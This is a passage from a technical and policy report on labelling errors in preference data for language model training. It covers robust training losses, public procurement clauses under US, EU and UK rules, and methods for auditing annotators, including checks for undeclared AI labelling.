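At a gap of 1, a label favoring the worse answer is more likely to be a genuine minority preference than a flip, so reversing it would usually be a mistake. Reversal is more likely to be right than wrong only above a gap of about 1.4. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, or about 11 for UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs. At that gap, only about one in 60,000 unflipped labels would favor the worse answer. In practice, preferences are rarely so lopsided, and a detector has to estimate the gap from the same faulty labels.

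In simulations by Luo and colleagues, how well the method worked depended on which pairs were mislabeled. When only pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5 had flipped labels, the method flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and less than 1% of the correctly labeled ones. It also cut the error in the direction of the learned preference, which determines how the model ranks answers, from 0.150 with DPO to 0.092. Correct labels would have given 0.078. When labels were flipped at random across all kinds of pairs, the method estimated the strength of preferences much better but only reduced the direction error from 0.383 to 0.378, compared with 0.150 for correct labels.

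Asking another annotator is the way to learn more about close pairs, because a second independent label contains information that no loss function can extract from the first.

### When the errors follow a pattern

All the flips so far were random, apart from any errors already in the datasets. Real annotators also make systematic errors, which can make a robust method harmful. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with two kinds of flips. One was random, and the other reversed labels according to answer length, so that shorter answers tended to win. The paper then measured how often the model ranked the answers in test pairs correctly. Dr. DPO is a robust method that reduces the influence of pairs with high losses. GAPO, which the paper introduces, gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks most when the model's parameters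 are slightly disturbed.

| Method | No flips | 40% flipped at random | 40% flipped by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

When labels were flipped at random, Dr. DPO beat plain DPO at every flip rate. When they were flipped based on length, it did worse than DPO at flip rates of 20% and above, and worse than chance at 40%. GAPO did better at lower rates but only matched DPO at the highest rate.

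The example of the coffee-stained jumper suggests how this can happen. Suppose the blotting answer is a paragraph long, the bleach answer is one line, and a hurried annotator picks the shorter one. Suppose also that many other labels contain the same error.

1. Brevity predicts a large share of the labels, so the model learns to favor short answers.
2. In another pair, a careful annotator correctly prefers a long answer. The model now contradicts that label.
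3. The robust loss treats the contradiction as a sign of error and gives the pair less weight.
4. With the correct labels weakened, the preference for short answers grows.

Systematic errors can start this cycle, but random errors can't, because no feature of the answers predicts them. An algorithm that uses only the labels can't distinguish systematic errors from real preferences. For example, annotators who pick short answers out of haste produce the same labels as annotators who really want short answers.

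Luo and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method. If the flipped labels match what a different preference would have produced, the initial DPO training moves towards that preference, and the later reweighting stays near it. In their simulations with flips linked to an irrelevant feature, DPO's error in direction was 0.591 and their method's was 0.566, while correct labels would have given 0.153.

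Some patterns in labelling errors are harmless. For example, an annotator may tend to pick whichever answer appears first, but if the order is random, this habit is unrelated to what the answers say, and the errors behave like random ones. Nishimori and colleagues prove a version of this, but their analysis assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the content of the pair. The guarantee for UDPO extends to errors that do depend on content, as long as every kind of pair is labelled correctly more than half the time. If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong, the loss treats the correct labels as the errors to be corrected.

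An algorithm can correct better for wrong labels if it is given features that help predict which labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a small model that uses features such as the lengths of the answers to predict the chance that each pair's label was flipped. They flipped 40% of the UltraFeedback labels according to a hidden rule based on such features and trained Llama 3.1 8B. Plain DPO then ranked 65.0% of clean test pairs correctly, robust DPO 64.0% and their method 78.9%. On a smaller language model, their method scored only about two points lower than training on labels without added flips.

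These results are impressive, but the test suited the method. The hidden rule had the same mathematical form as the model used to detect it, although the detector was given only the lengths. Its features were the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer was longer. The detector can therefore learn that annotators make more errors on pairs of very unequal length, but not that they wrongly favor the longer answer. At best it would treat the labels on all pairs with a large difference in length as less reliable, including the correct ones.

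### Which errors call for better data

A better algorithm helps most when the wrong labels are random mistakes on pairs where one answer is clearly better. Even then, the mistakes still do some harm. UDPO lost 5 points on HH-RLHF when 40% of the labels were flipped, and in *CompassDPO*, the best method's share of unsafe answers rose from 13.0% to 22.1% when 30% were flipped. But in both cases, switching from plain DPO to the better algorithm helped at least as much as keeping plain DPO and removing the added flips would have.

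More pairs can also make up for random errors. A random error rate of $\varepsilon$ shrinks the average signal in a label by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so for close pairs a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to measure a preference equally well. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Cutting the rate from 20% to 10% therefore helps about as much as collecting 78% more pairs, and a developer can compare the price of those pairs with the price of more careful labelling.

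Correcting systematic errors requires better data, because a robust loss may reinforce them. The developer has to change the instructions or the annotators, or have the affected pairs relabelled by a stricter procedure. If the pattern is well understood, modelling it as Xu, Ye and colleagues did may make the existing labels usable, but someone still has to establish that the pattern is an error and not a preference.

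Real datasets probably contain both kinds of error. The length experiment shows that the same robust loss can help with one kind and do more harm than plain DPO with the other, so it makes sense to look for patterns in the errors before choosing a robust loss.

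## What public buyers can require of preference data

Finding patterns in labelling errors requires records of who labelled each pair and which instructions they followed. Public bodies buy a great deal of AI and can demand these records in their contracts, but how much they can expect to get depends on what they are buying.

### Three kinds of purchase

Suppose a city council wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. The simplest option is to buy access to a finished model. The developer has already collected its preference data for all its customers, so the council sees only the model's answers and any documents that come with it. Those documents can be vague. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, quotes the system card for GPT-5 (OpenAI's published description of the model), which lists among its training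 data "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate." A reader can't tell from this who labelled the preference pairs, or whether an AI model did. The council can reasonably ask for better documents, time to test the model and notice of changes. It is very unlikely to get the raw labels, and a reseller wouldn't have them.

The council could instead pay a vendor to fine-tune a model for its own use. It still can't get the preference data behind the original model, but the vendor may collect new preference pairs about housing benefit. The council can demand all of these pairs, along with the labels, the instructions and the training settings. It can also have the vendor train the model with and without the new pairs, using the same algorithm, which is the most direct way to find out what the pairs contributed.

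A public body can also buy preference data without a model, say 10,000 labelled pairs of answers about housing benefit, and use it to train several models or share it with councils. A national agency or a public research institute is more likely to do this than a single council. The buyer has no model to test on delivery, but because the labels are the product, it can demand a complete record of how the annotators produced them.

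### What US agencies can ask for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is the general memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how US federal agencies should buy AI. In it, OMB strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they want instead of the method. When agencies run independent tests, they must use data they choose themselves, and the vendor should have no access to it. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent.

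Under that ban, if an agency's staff compare two answers to a resident's question, the vendor can't turn the comparison into a preference pair for its commercial models unless the agency agrees. It is less clear whether M-25-22 also covers a contract for preference data alone. Its definition of an AI system includes data systems that exist mainly to develop AI, so a labelled dataset might qualify.

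In December 2025 a second memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, added rules for language models. It implements an executive order against "woke AI", under which the models that agencies buy must be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
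- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, the known risks and the test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

A data card could describe preference data, but OMB doesn't set a minimum level of detail and notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. Hickok objects that vendors can therefore meet the requirement with generic answers.

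An agency that wants more information can ask about post-training, the part of training that includes preference training. OMB's examples of what to ask about include actions that affect how factual the answers are, and any development work outside the United States. But OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights (the trained parameters). A vendor could argue that its preference data is just as sensitive.

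OMB recommends making these requirements a condition of payment. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), warned vendors that breaking such a condition could end the contract or bring liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. This gives vendors reason to be accurate but also to promise as little as possible. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

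The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, puts the memo into practice and goes further on data. The letter says officers should ask bidders where their data came from and how they manage it. The attached contract clause requires vendors to give advance notice of important changes to their training data sources, but only "to the extent known and disclosable". A vendor that adapts another company's model must, on request, disclose any fine-tuning and explain how it is likely to change the model's behavior.

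The part of the clause headed "Pre- and post-training information" covers system prompts, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and monitoring after release, but not training data such as preference data. The letter also leaves out the contracts under which private organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

None of these three documents mentions preference data, labels or annotators. An official who wants to ask about them can still rely on more general wording:

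| Existing wording | Question it could support |
|---|---|
| M-26-04: post-training actions that affect factuality | How did annotators check facts, and what did they do when they couldn't? |
| M-26-04: development outside the United States | In which countries did the annotators work? |
| Department of Energy: where the data came from | Did people or AI models label the preference pairs? |
| Department of Energy: changes to training data sources | Has an AI labeller replaced the annotators? |
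| Department of Energy: fine-tuning of another company's model | Did the vendor add preference training, and with whose labels? |

The question about factuality has the best support, because preference training can change a model's truthfulness a good deal. The question about countries is weaker, because a vendor could argue that labelling isn't development work.

### The EU, the UK and technical standards

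Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage how they prepare their training data, including annotation and labelling. Providers must also describe their labelling procedures in their technical documentation. These duties would naturally cover preference pairs, although the Act doesn't name them. A system that decides who qualifies for housing benefit would count as high-risk, while one that only answers general questions about the benefit probably wouldn't.

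The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to write detailed technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has listed the standards in its Official Journal.

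Legal 500 notes that since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers alignment and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but it describes sources by broad type. A buyer won't learn from it who the annotators were or how often they agreed. The fuller documentation goes to regulators on request, and companies that build on the model get a shorter version, so a public buyer may have to ask its supplier for the shorter version.

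EU buyers can also use voluntary model contract clauses, which a network of public buyers updated in March 2025 with the Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems turns the Act's data governance rules into promises by the supplier. A buyer could put those promises in a contract now instead of waiting for December 2027, but would have to add its own terms on annotators and labels.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its public buyers work mainly from guidance. The government's 2020 guidelines on AI procurement advise them to look for flaws and possible bias in the data before they start buying. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of certain algorithmic tools, including information about the data behind them. A department that must complete one of these records has good reason to ask its supplier about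 preference data.

ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, includes guidance on organizing labelling, and the IEEE 3119 standard sets out steps for buying AI. Both are general, so a buyer still has to write the requirements for preference data.

### Whether to specify the data or the results

The main argument for specifying results is that a public buyer mostly cares about how a model behaves. The same preference pairs can help one model and not another, so even excellent data doesn't guarantee a good assistant. A contract that specifies results also leaves the vendor free to adopt a better method, such as online training. The buyer can also test a model without the developer's cooperation, even when buying through a reseller.

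Price also limits what an agency can require in practice. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in 2025 to supply its Grok model to the federal government for $0.42 per agency. At that price, an agency can't expect a custom account of how annotators worked, although the government as a whole has more bargaining power than the price suggests.

Specifying results has a weakness, because tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. Suppose annotators tended to favor confident answers. The council's assistant might do well on common questions and still give a confident wrong answer to a tenant whose partner moves out halfway through a claim. If a test does catch the mistake, the score won't show whether the cause was wrong labels, unclear instructions or the algorithm. Hickok also points out that vendors can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that M-26-04 relies on vendors'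 own scores. Secret test data, as in M-25-22, reduces that problem.

A buyer that specifies the data can trace such faults to their cause and fix the labels. It can also reuse the data when a newer model replaces the old one. But it may pay for requirements that make no difference. No one has shown, for example, that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better language model. Detailed demands may also drive away vendors who regard their methods as trade secrets.

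The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many US agencies, shifted its requirements from data towards results while drafting its own clause for language models in 2026. The March draft would have required contractors to disclose their training methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The June draft dealt mainly with protecting government data, but it also tightened the rules on political bias. It listed the selection of training data and fine-tuning among the ways a contractor might introduce such bias (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

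The final clause took effect on October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced the detailed rules on bias with a duty to make reasonable efforts to train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less truthful. A company that builds on someone else's model must still meet the clause, but Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the company may depend on the developer for the information it needs.

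According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA's final clause gives the government ownership of anything a contractor develops specifically for it and bars contractors from training on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. An agency that buys fine-tuning therefore has to authorize training on its own prompts in the contract. It should also name the preference pairs and labels as deliverables to prevent later disputes over who owns them. The clause applies only when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, so it probably doesn't cover a contract for preference data alone.

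A buyer of access to a finished model has to rely mainly on tests, because the preference data isn't available. A buyer of preference data has no model to test yet, so it has to specify how the supplier collects the labels. A buyer of fine-tuning can do both, which is worthwhile because a failed test is much easier to act on when the labels are available.

### A draft specification

This report proposes the ten clauses below for preference data contracts. A buyer of fine-tuning could also apply them to the new preference pairs. The numbers are starting points, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

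> **1. Annotators.** The supplier shall report how it recruited and screened annotators, their languages, countries and relevant expertise, and how many pairs each labelled. The buyer shall approve the screening test.

This exposes a mismatch between the annotators and the people the model will serve. One such mismatch involved the Chatbot Arena volunteers, whose labels made a model much less safe. The buyer needs to see the test used to screen annotators because a test that admits only people who agree with its author will hide real disagreement.

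> **2. Instructions.** The supplier shall deliver every version of the instructions, including worked examples and replies to annotators' questions, and shall record which version applied to each label.

An unclear instruction can lead every annotator to the same wrong choice, and voting won't reveal the mistake. If a council changes its instructions, asking first for complete answers about housing benefit and later for short ones, annotators who follow both instructions will seem to contradict themselves.

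> **3. Labels per pair.** Three annotators shall independently label a random 10% of the training pairs and every pair in the test set. One label is enough for the remaining pairs.

Having more than one annotator label some of the same pairs shows how often annotators disagree and on which kinds of question. These pairs have to be selected at random because a supplier could otherwise choose easy ones. Labelling more pairs this way may be worth the cost for questions with a right answer, such as whether a student can claim housing benefit.

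> **4. Repeated pairs.** Each annotator shall label a random 5% of their pairs again after at least a week, without access to the earlier label. Half of the repeats shall show the two answers in reverse order.

Repeats help distinguish one person's inconsistency from differences between people. If annotators change their choice more often when the order of the answers is reversed, the order is influencing them. With 10,000 training pairs, the overlap adds 2,000 labels and the repeats add 600, which is 26% more than one label per pair.

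> **5. Raw labels.** The supplier shall deliver every label as the annotator gave it, before any voting, averaging or correction, with a pseudonymous annotator ID, the time taken and the order of the answers.

A buyer who receives only majority labels can't tell a unanimous choice from a two-to-one split, or spot an annotator who always picks the longer answer. Annotator IDs let the buyer study one person's habits without knowing who that person is. In the EU and the UK, records with such IDs may still count as personal data, so the contract should state who keeps the key that links IDs to names and when they must delete it.

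> **6. AI labellers.** The supplier shall mark every label that an AI model produced or suggested, name the model and its version, and deliver the prompt. Annotators shall record any use of AI tools.

Different AI labellers often make the same mistakes, so a dataset with undisclosed AI labels can look more reliable than it is. Banning AI altogether could backfire, because the most effective protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* let annotators consult AI models, and some annotators would probably use AI anyway without disclosing it.

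> **7. Strength of preference.** Annotators shall use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle and a separate option for "unable to judge".

If annotators must pick a winner, a near-tie gets the same kind of label as a clear preference. Slight preferences also seem less stable than strong ones, so a buyer may want to give them less weight. A separate "can't judge" option shows where annotators lack knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the rules on housing benefit shouldn't have to record a tie between a correct answer and a wrong one.

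> **8. Filtering.** The supplier shall deliver the pairs it removed as well as those it kept, with the reason for each removal.

Filtering can change which tasks a dataset covers, as it did with the first version of UltraMix. A buyer can restore useful pairs only if the supplier has kept them. The buyer can also use the removed pairs to measure what agreement was before filtering.

> **9. Pay and conditions.** The supplier shall report annotators' hourly earnings, working hours and typical time per pair, and any bonus or penalty for speed or agreement. Annotators shall earn at least the legal minimum wage where they work.

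Fair treatment is reason enough for this clause, but pay also affects the labels. At 50 cents a pair, an annotator who spends five minutes checking a benefit rule earns $6 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $30. If hurried annotators tend to pick the shorter answer, the pay scheme creates a systematic error. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues can create another, because it rewards annotators for guessing what their colleagues will choose.

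> **10. Changes.** The supplier shall give 30 days' notice before changing the annotators, instructions, AI labellers or filters, and shall collect labels for the same fixed set of pairs before and after the change.

If a vendor changes annotators without notice, a buyer could mistake the effect for a change in what people want. The Department of Energy clause covers only changes reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, so much depends on which changes the vendor judges to qualify. The buyer can measure the effect directly if the old and new annotators label the same set of pairs.

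A buyer of access to a finished model can't enforce most of these clauses, but could use them as questions for the developer. Even short answers about who the annotators were and how many labels came from AI models would reveal more than the line in the GPT-5 system card.

### How an agreement target can backfire

The specification deliberately omits a minimum level of annotator agreement, although this is an obvious thing to require. Suppose a supplier has collected 10,000 pairs. Two annotators agree 90% of the time on the 6,000 pairs where one answer is clearly better, but only 55% of the time on the 4,000 contested pairs. Overall agreement is then 76%, below the 85% the contract requires.

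The supplier can meet the target by dropping 3,000 of the contested pairs:

| | Clear pairs | Contested pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 6,000 | 4,000 | 76% |
| After dropping 3,000 contested pairs | 6,000 | 1,000 | 85% |
| After adding 3,000 clear pairs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 86.5% |

The council would receive 10,000 pairs and a higher agreement figure, but no annotator would have become more accurate, and three quarters of the contested pairs would be gone. The lost pairs might include those the council most needed, such as pairs that show whether an answer about a rejected claim should explain how to appeal or only give the deadline. The experiments on disagreement at Meta and by Ali and colleagues offer little support for filtering out contested pairs in this way.

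A supplier could also meet the target by simplifying the instructions. If annotators learn to choose the longer answer whenever they are unsure, they will agree on nearly all the doubtful pairs. This would raise the agreement figure by introducing a systematic error of the kind that a robust loss may reinforce.

A safer contract would pay the supplier for following the procedure and reporting agreement honestly, whatever the figure. The buyer should draw the sample used to measure agreement from all the pairs collected, including those the supplier later removed. A minimum score makes more sense for a separate set of check pairs whose answers experts have verified, such as questions about the income limit for housing benefit. The buyer should mix these with the ordinary pairs and keep the supplier from knowing which ones they are.

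## How a buyer can audit preference data

A contract that requires raw labels and repeated pairs achieves little unless someone examines the delivered data. Public buyers have little guidance on how to do this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* lists data quality and the origin of training data as things to assess, but gives no method for checking labels.

Suppose a national benefits agency has bought 50,000 preference pairs from a supplier with 500 annotators. The contract followed the draft specification, so a tenth of the pairs each have judgments from three annotators, and every annotator judged 5% of their pairs twice. The audit starts with the records, because the other checks depend on them.

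### Checking the records

The agency should have received 63,000 labels: one for each pair, another 10,000 for the pairs with three labels, and 3,000 repeats. A program can check that every label has an annotator ID, the time taken, the order of the answers and the version of the instructions, and that the chosen answer for each pair in the final file is the one the raw labels favor.

Suppose 4% of the chosen answers contradict the raw labels, and the supplier exported all of these pairs in the same week. That suggests a software fault, which the supplier can correct at almost no cost. Missing labels are more serious. If 40 annotators have no raw labels, the agency can't tell whether the supplier lost them or never had them, and most of the later checks can't cover those annotators' work.

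### Relabelling a sample blind

Next, the agency hires its own panel of people who know the benefit rules. They judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the delivered labels. To estimate an agreement rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, at 95% confidence, the sample needs this many pairs:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the agency expects agreement of about 70% and wants a margin of 3 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900 pairs. A margin of 5 points takes about 320. The size of the delivery hardly matters, and 900 pairs would do almost as well for a delivery of five million. The agency needs more pairs if it wants to divide the results more finely. A topic that makes up a tenth of the delivery gets only 90 of the 900 pairs, so its margin is 9.5 points.

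The agency needs a baseline for the result. If three panel members label each pair, it can calculate how often they agree with one another. Suppose they agree 72% of the time, and each agrees with the delivered labels 70% of the time. The annotators are then about as good as another panel member, by the panel's standard. If the second figure were 58%, something would be wrong, but the agency couldn't tell what from the number alone.

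*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and interviews with ten people who have worked on annotation teams. It distinguishes five sources of trouble, each with a different remedy. The examples here are invented.

| Source | Example in the delivery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator missed an out-of-date income limit | Retrain or remove annotators |
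| Ambiguity | The instructions don't cover whether to mention appeals | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The prompt omits whether the tenant has a partner | Add the information or drop the pair |
| Subjectivity | One annotator likes a warmer tone | Define what counts as better |
| Identity | An AI model labelled a pair meant for a person | Remove the labeller |

Panel members should note why they chose an answer, at least when the choice was difficult. The panel should also include people who didn't help write the supplier's instructions, in case those instructions misled everyone in the same way.

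### Asking the same annotators again

The contract's 3,000 repeats measure how often annotators agree with themselves after a week or more. If the figure is only 60%, about 28% of labels are wrong, by the earlier conversion. If annotators repeat their own choices but disagree with the panel, they are probably applying a different standard, which more careful work won't fix.

An agency without a repeats clause would have to ask annotators to come back and judge pairs again. It is easier to get 90 people to judge 20 pairs each than to get 900 people to judge one each, but the agency then needs more pairs, because some annotators are more consistent than others and the agency learns less about the whole group from 20 repeats by one person. As with AI labellers that share errors, if $m$ results from the same annotator have a correlation of $\rho$, the agency needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many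 pairs as it would if the results were independent. This factor is called the Kish design effect.

With 20 pairs per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the buyer needs about 1,750 pairs instead of 900.

| Pairs per annotator | Factor | Pairs needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,080 | 215 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,300 | 130 |
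| 20 | 1.95 | 1,750 | 88 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 3,090 | 62 |

A correlation of 0.05 would mean that annotators' true rates of self-agreement have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The 16 workers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues varied less than that, so the true correlation may be lower than 0.05. The blind panel's sample doesn't need this correction, because the agency draws it at random from the whole delivery and gets only about two pairs from each annotator.

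Annotators' judgments can also be correlated, for example because they work in the same office. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who label preference pairs. In their illustration, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent ones. A larger sample can restore the lost precision, but it can't correct a shift that affects everyone, such as tired annotators all becoming more lenient.

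A buyer can also repeat a question in different words. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that meant the same thing. They note that no consistency check will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the buyer meant. To find such misunderstandings, the agency has to interview some annotators.

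### Swapping the order of the answers

Half of the contract's repeats show the two answers in reverse order. Suppose annotators make the same choice 73% of the time when the order stays the same and 63% when it is reversed. With 1,500 repeats of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so the order clearly affects their choices.

*AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a simple way to separate the two influences. Let $s(A,B)$ be the score when A comes first, from +2 if the first answer is much better to −2 if the second is. Then

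$$\text{difference in quality} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of order} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

An annotator who gives +1 in both orders preferred whichever answer came first, so the difference in quality is 0 and the effect of order is 1. If the score is +1 with A first and −2 with B first, the annotator preferred A both times, and the difference in quality is 1.5 and the effect of order is −0.5.

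The direction of the effect can vary, so the agency shouldn't assume it knows which answer will be favored. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one AI judge favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) changed about 9% of its choices when the order changed. It leaned towards the second answer in one set of questions but had almost no overall lean in another.

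If the supplier randomized the order of the answers, the agency only needs more pairs of the same kind. The effect does real harm if the order was not random, for example if the newer model's answer always came first.

The final file can also skew the agency's own tests, because preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that appeared to work when it was tested with the chosen answer always in first place. Its accuracy fell to 19.2% when the answers were swapped, because it had mostly learned to prefer the first one.

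### Inserting pairs with a known answer

The agency has to prepare hidden check pairs with expert-verified answers before labelling starts. Ten pairs are too few to judge one annotator, since someone guessing at random gets at least seven right 17% of the time. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15, a random guesser passes only 2% of the time, while an annotator who is right 90% of the time passes 99% of the time. About six of 500 such careful annotators would still fail by chance, so a failed check justifies reviewing more of someone's work but not withholding their pay. If nearly everyone fails the same pair, the agency should suspect that its answer is wrong or its instructions are faulty.

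At 20 pairs for each of 500 annotators, this costs 10,000 extra labels. Statistical methods promise to infer annotator quality more cheaply. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use pairs in which a stronger model wrote one answer and a weaker model the other. If attentive people choose the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, an annotator with attentiveness $\eta$ (from 0 to 1) chooses it with probability

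$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

When $\mu$ is 0.7, an annotator who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. But if $\mu$ were 0.6, the same annotator would be perfectly attentive, so Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate $\mu$.

This is very imprecise for the agency's purposes. With 120 pairs per annotator, a rate of 60% has a margin of about 9 points, so attentiveness could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.94. Forty expert labels would also leave $\mu$ uncertain by 14 points. The method is better at finding a careless group of annotators than a careless individual, and it can misclassify unusual taste as inattention.

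*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting labels to estimate each annotator's reliability and the true preference for each pair together. This assumes that every pair has a true preference. That is reasonable for income limits, but for tone the method would mark annotators with minority tastes as unreliable.

### Looking for a preference for length

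Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 64% of the delivered pairs. That may be fine, because a longer answer about benefits is often more complete. The buyer can check by comparing the delivered labels with the panel's. Say the panel chose the longer answer in 56% of its 900 pairs, the delivered labels favored it in 64% of the same pairs, and the two disagreed on 270. The delivered label must then have favored the longer answer in 171 of those disagreements. If the disagreements were unrelated to length, that number would be about 135, give or take 16, so the annotators are giving length more weight than the panel does.

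A buyer can use specially written pairs of answers to test whether annotators prefer length or completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of pair to test AI judges. In the first, the longer answer adds words but no new facts. In the second, the shorter answer leaves out something important. An annotator who prefers length picks the longer answer in both, while one who prefers completeness picks it mainly in the second.

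A buyer can also train a reward model on the delivered data and test it for biases, such as a preference for longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports such a test on math problems. One reward model preferred the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 49.5% of the time when it was the shorter one. Another model had the opposite bias, preferring the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was longer and 81.2% when it was shorter.

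A length bias is worth finding because training can magnify it, according to work cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). But balancing the lengths in the data is a risky fix. In another study cited there, it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Relabelling the affected pairs costs more but avoids that problem.

Such a bias can also hide a more dangerous one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to medical cases and found that the answers people preferred were longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical measures. The benefits agency could similarly check whether the chosen answers contain fewer factual errors than the rejected ones.

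Length is the most familiar pattern to check for, but there are others. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes an automatic search for features that predict people's choices. The strongest feature the search found in HH-RLHF was "includes educational content". *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a free toolkit for finding which personality traits a preference dataset rewards. If the agency tests 50 features at the usual 5% significance level, two or three will look important by chance, so it should search for features in half of the data and confirm them in the other half.

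With timestamps and annotator IDs, a buyer can also look for labels that drift during a long session, after many distressing prompts, or when the instructions change, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no evidence that annotators' strain has biased any particular dataset.

### Looking for undeclared AI labelling

Quality checks that measure agreement between annotators can reward cheating. If 50 annotators paste their pairs into the same chatbot and submit its choices, they will agree with one another more than honest annotators do. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much annotators agree beyond what an AI model's labels explain.

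The buyer has an AI model label the pairs, then looks only at those that the model gave the same label, say A. Suppose honest annotators choose A on 80% of these pairs, and two of them agree on the same pair 80% of the time. Their labels for two *different* pairs would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 12-point difference is the annotator's score, and it reflects information that the AI model didn't supply. An annotator who copies the model always answers A on these pairs, which matches an honest colleague's label 80% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so the copier scores zero.

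To test the method, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the annotators of 10,461 preference comparisons with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. An honest annotator scored higher than a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for four other methods. But the buyer's labels also came from GPT-4, and the method works less well when the buyer's model differs from the one the annotators used. Some honest annotators also scored lower than the average cheat, so a buyer can use the scores to decide whom to investigate, but not as proof that someone cheated.

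Self-agreement is another clue to whether a person or a model chose the labels. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* repeated its choice on 98.6% of 493 identical pairs, compared with 68 to 74% for people in the studies of repeated labels. An annotator who repeats 98% of difficult choices after a week is worth investigating. Low self-agreement doesn't show that a person chose the labels, since AI labellers can be inconsistent too. The time taken isn't conclusive either, although a string of ten-second judgements on 600 words of text is hard to explain innocently.

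Undeclared AI labels may be accurate, but the agency has still paid for people's judgements and not received them.

### Published audits

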